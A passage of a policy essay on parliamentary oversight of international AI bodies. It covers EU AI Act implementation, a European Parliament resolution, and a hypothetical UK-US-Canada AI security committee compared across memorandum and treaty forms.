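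A related meeting the next day, on the EU's existing AI Act, was more concrete. Keuten (2026), in *Échange interparlementaire*, reported on it for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on the Act, told the visitors that by March only eight member states had named the authority that was to serve as their central contact point. They had been required to do so since August 2025. Members of national parliaments can use that information, for example to ask a minister why their country is late. The working group meets every month and has questioned the Commission's AI Office, so it would be a good place to ask about foreign testing institutes.

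On 12 November the full European Parliament adopted its resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times reported that members called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and wanted the EU to take a leading role. They also proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would help committees study the effects of AI and AI laws.

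The November resolution is non-binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*, so neither the Commission nor the member states have to act on it. However, the large majority in favor shows that a treaty would probably pass. The European Parliament's vote in March had much more force, because the EU couldn't have joined the Council of Europe's AI convention without Parliament's consent.

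The nuclear model is of little help in designing parliamentary oversight. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives parliaments no role after ratification, and governments send diplomats to its review conferences every five years. Members of the European Parliament who want a say in what a new AI body does will have to ask for rights that the treaty doesn't contain.

The proposed observatory is meant to be budget-neutral, so it would presumably take staff from existing services. Kefalogiannis's draft gave it no regulatory powers but proposed that it be invited to the European AI Board, where the member states' representatives coordinate. Its role there would resemble that of the two observers at Europol's management board. Observers can't stop a decision, but they hear about it early enough to ask questions.

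### One committee in three versions

Suppose the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada create a permanent AI security committee. Each country appoints two officials, and a small joint staff works in Ottawa. The committee receives reports of serious AI incidents and runs classified tests on unreleased models. A body like this is plausible, since Willy and Bilgin (2026) have proposed in *AI Safety for Middle Powers* that Canada and the EU set up trusted channels for early warning and make their incident reports compatible.

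The governments could found the committee in three ways:

- Under a memorandum, they say that they will share incident reports. Companies let the committee test their models voluntarily.
- Under a treaty without binding powers, they have a legal duty to report incidents to the committee within 48 hours. The committee can only recommend what to do about a model.
- Under a treaty with binding powers, any two of the three governments can also order a 90-day delay before a model's release in all three countries.

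Assume that both treaties need ratification, and that the president concludes the one without binding powers as an executive agreement.

| Version | Legislature | What it learns about the founding | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | UK Parliament | Whatever ministers announce | When ministers choose | Nothing directly |
| Memorandum | US Congress | The text, if officials judge it significant and didn't make it under defence or intelligence authority | The month after the governments finalise it | Nothing directly; it could cut funds or pass a law |
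| Memorandum | Parliament of Canada | Whatever ministers announce | When ministers choose | Nothing directly |
| Treaty without binding powers | UK Parliament | The text and an explanation | At least 21 sitting days before ratification, except in exceptional cases | The Commons can delay ratification repeatedly |
| Treaty without binding powers | US Congress | The text | The month after the governments finalise it | Nothing directly; it could cut funds or pass a law |
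| Treaty without binding powers | Parliament of Canada | The text and an explanation | Normally 21 sitting days before ratification | Nothing; a motion doesn't bind the government |
| Treaty with binding powers | UK Parliament | The text, and a bill to make companies obey | Normally before ratification | It can reject or amend the bill |
| Treaty with binding powers | US Congress | The text, and legislation to make companies obey | Probably before the president commits the country | It can refuse approval or reject the legislation |
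| Treaty with binding powers | Parliament of Canada | The text, and a bill to make companies obey | Normally before ratification | It can reject or amend the bill |

Congress has much the same role under the memorandum as under the treaty without binding powers. Choosing a treaty over a memorandum makes more difference to the British and Canadian parliaments, where ministers have no general duty to disclose memoranda. All three legislatures have real power over the treaty with binding powers, mainly because companies will not have to obey the committee until each country has a law requiring it.

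#### What happens when the committee finds something

In the committee's second year, a classified test shows that an unreleased American model can disable the pumps in Canadian water plants. The committee meets two days later and concludes that the company should improve its safeguards before releasing the model.

If the committee is based on a memorandum, it asks the company to wait. No legislature has a general right to hear about this. Congress's intelligence committees should learn of it if an American intelligence agency helped with the test, but perhaps not if the Commerce Department's institute did the work alone. In Britain, no parliamentary committee both oversees the AI Security Institute and routinely sees classified information. Canada's committee of security-cleared parliamentarians has a better claim to be told because it can examine any department's national security work,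 but a minister could withhold operational details that came from the United States. Members of Congress may find out before anyone in the Canadian parliament, even though the pumps are Canadian.

The treaty without binding powers changes almost nothing for legislatures. Governments must now tell one another about incidents, but they have no new duty to tell their legislatures. Legislators learned about the committee's purpose through the vote or debate on the founding text, but not about its later work. They could have demanded regular reports then, and would find it much harder to get them afterwards.

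If the committee has binding powers, its British and Canadian members can outvote the American one and order a 90-day delay. The company then has a strong reason to complain. Its lawyers write to senators, somebody talks to a newspaper, and all three legislatures hear about the decision within days. In one respect, then, the most powerful version of the committee is the easiest to hold to account, because it affects people who can publicize its decisions. But legislators hear mostly the company's side. The committee can't publish the test results without helping potential attackers, so its officials may be unable to defend a good decision.

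Legislators could do little about the order before it ran out. The British and Canadian parliaments could each put pressure on their own minister, who had supported it. Congress could pass a law to stop enforcing such orders, but probably not within 90 days. Members of Congress would also have nobody suitable to blame, since the US representative had voted against the delay. Dahl's objection is most convincing here, because American citizens are subject to a decision by two governments they can't vote out.

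#### Building in better oversight

The founders could improve all three versions without publishing dangerous details. Each government could agree in the founding text to let the other members' cleared committees see the information it supplies. Ministers could then no longer cite originator control as a reason to withhold it, although Britain would still have to extend its committee's remit to cover the AI Security Institute.

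The three cleared committees could then meet once a year to compare what their officials had told them and to question the head of the joint staff. This would be more useful than three separate hearings, since officials could no longer blame a colleague whom the committee could not question. The public would see the annual figures on incidents, delays and tests, with an auditor's opinion on how the staff had counted them.

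An expiry date would be the most powerful addition and the riskiest. If the treaty lapsed unless all three legislatures renewed it every five years, ministers would have to explain what the committee had achieved. But one deadlocked legislature could end the treaty by accident. Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because the two houses of Congress and the president couldn't agree on a renewal. The founders could apply the expiry date only to the power to delay models, so that the three countries would keep warning one another about attacks during a deadlock.
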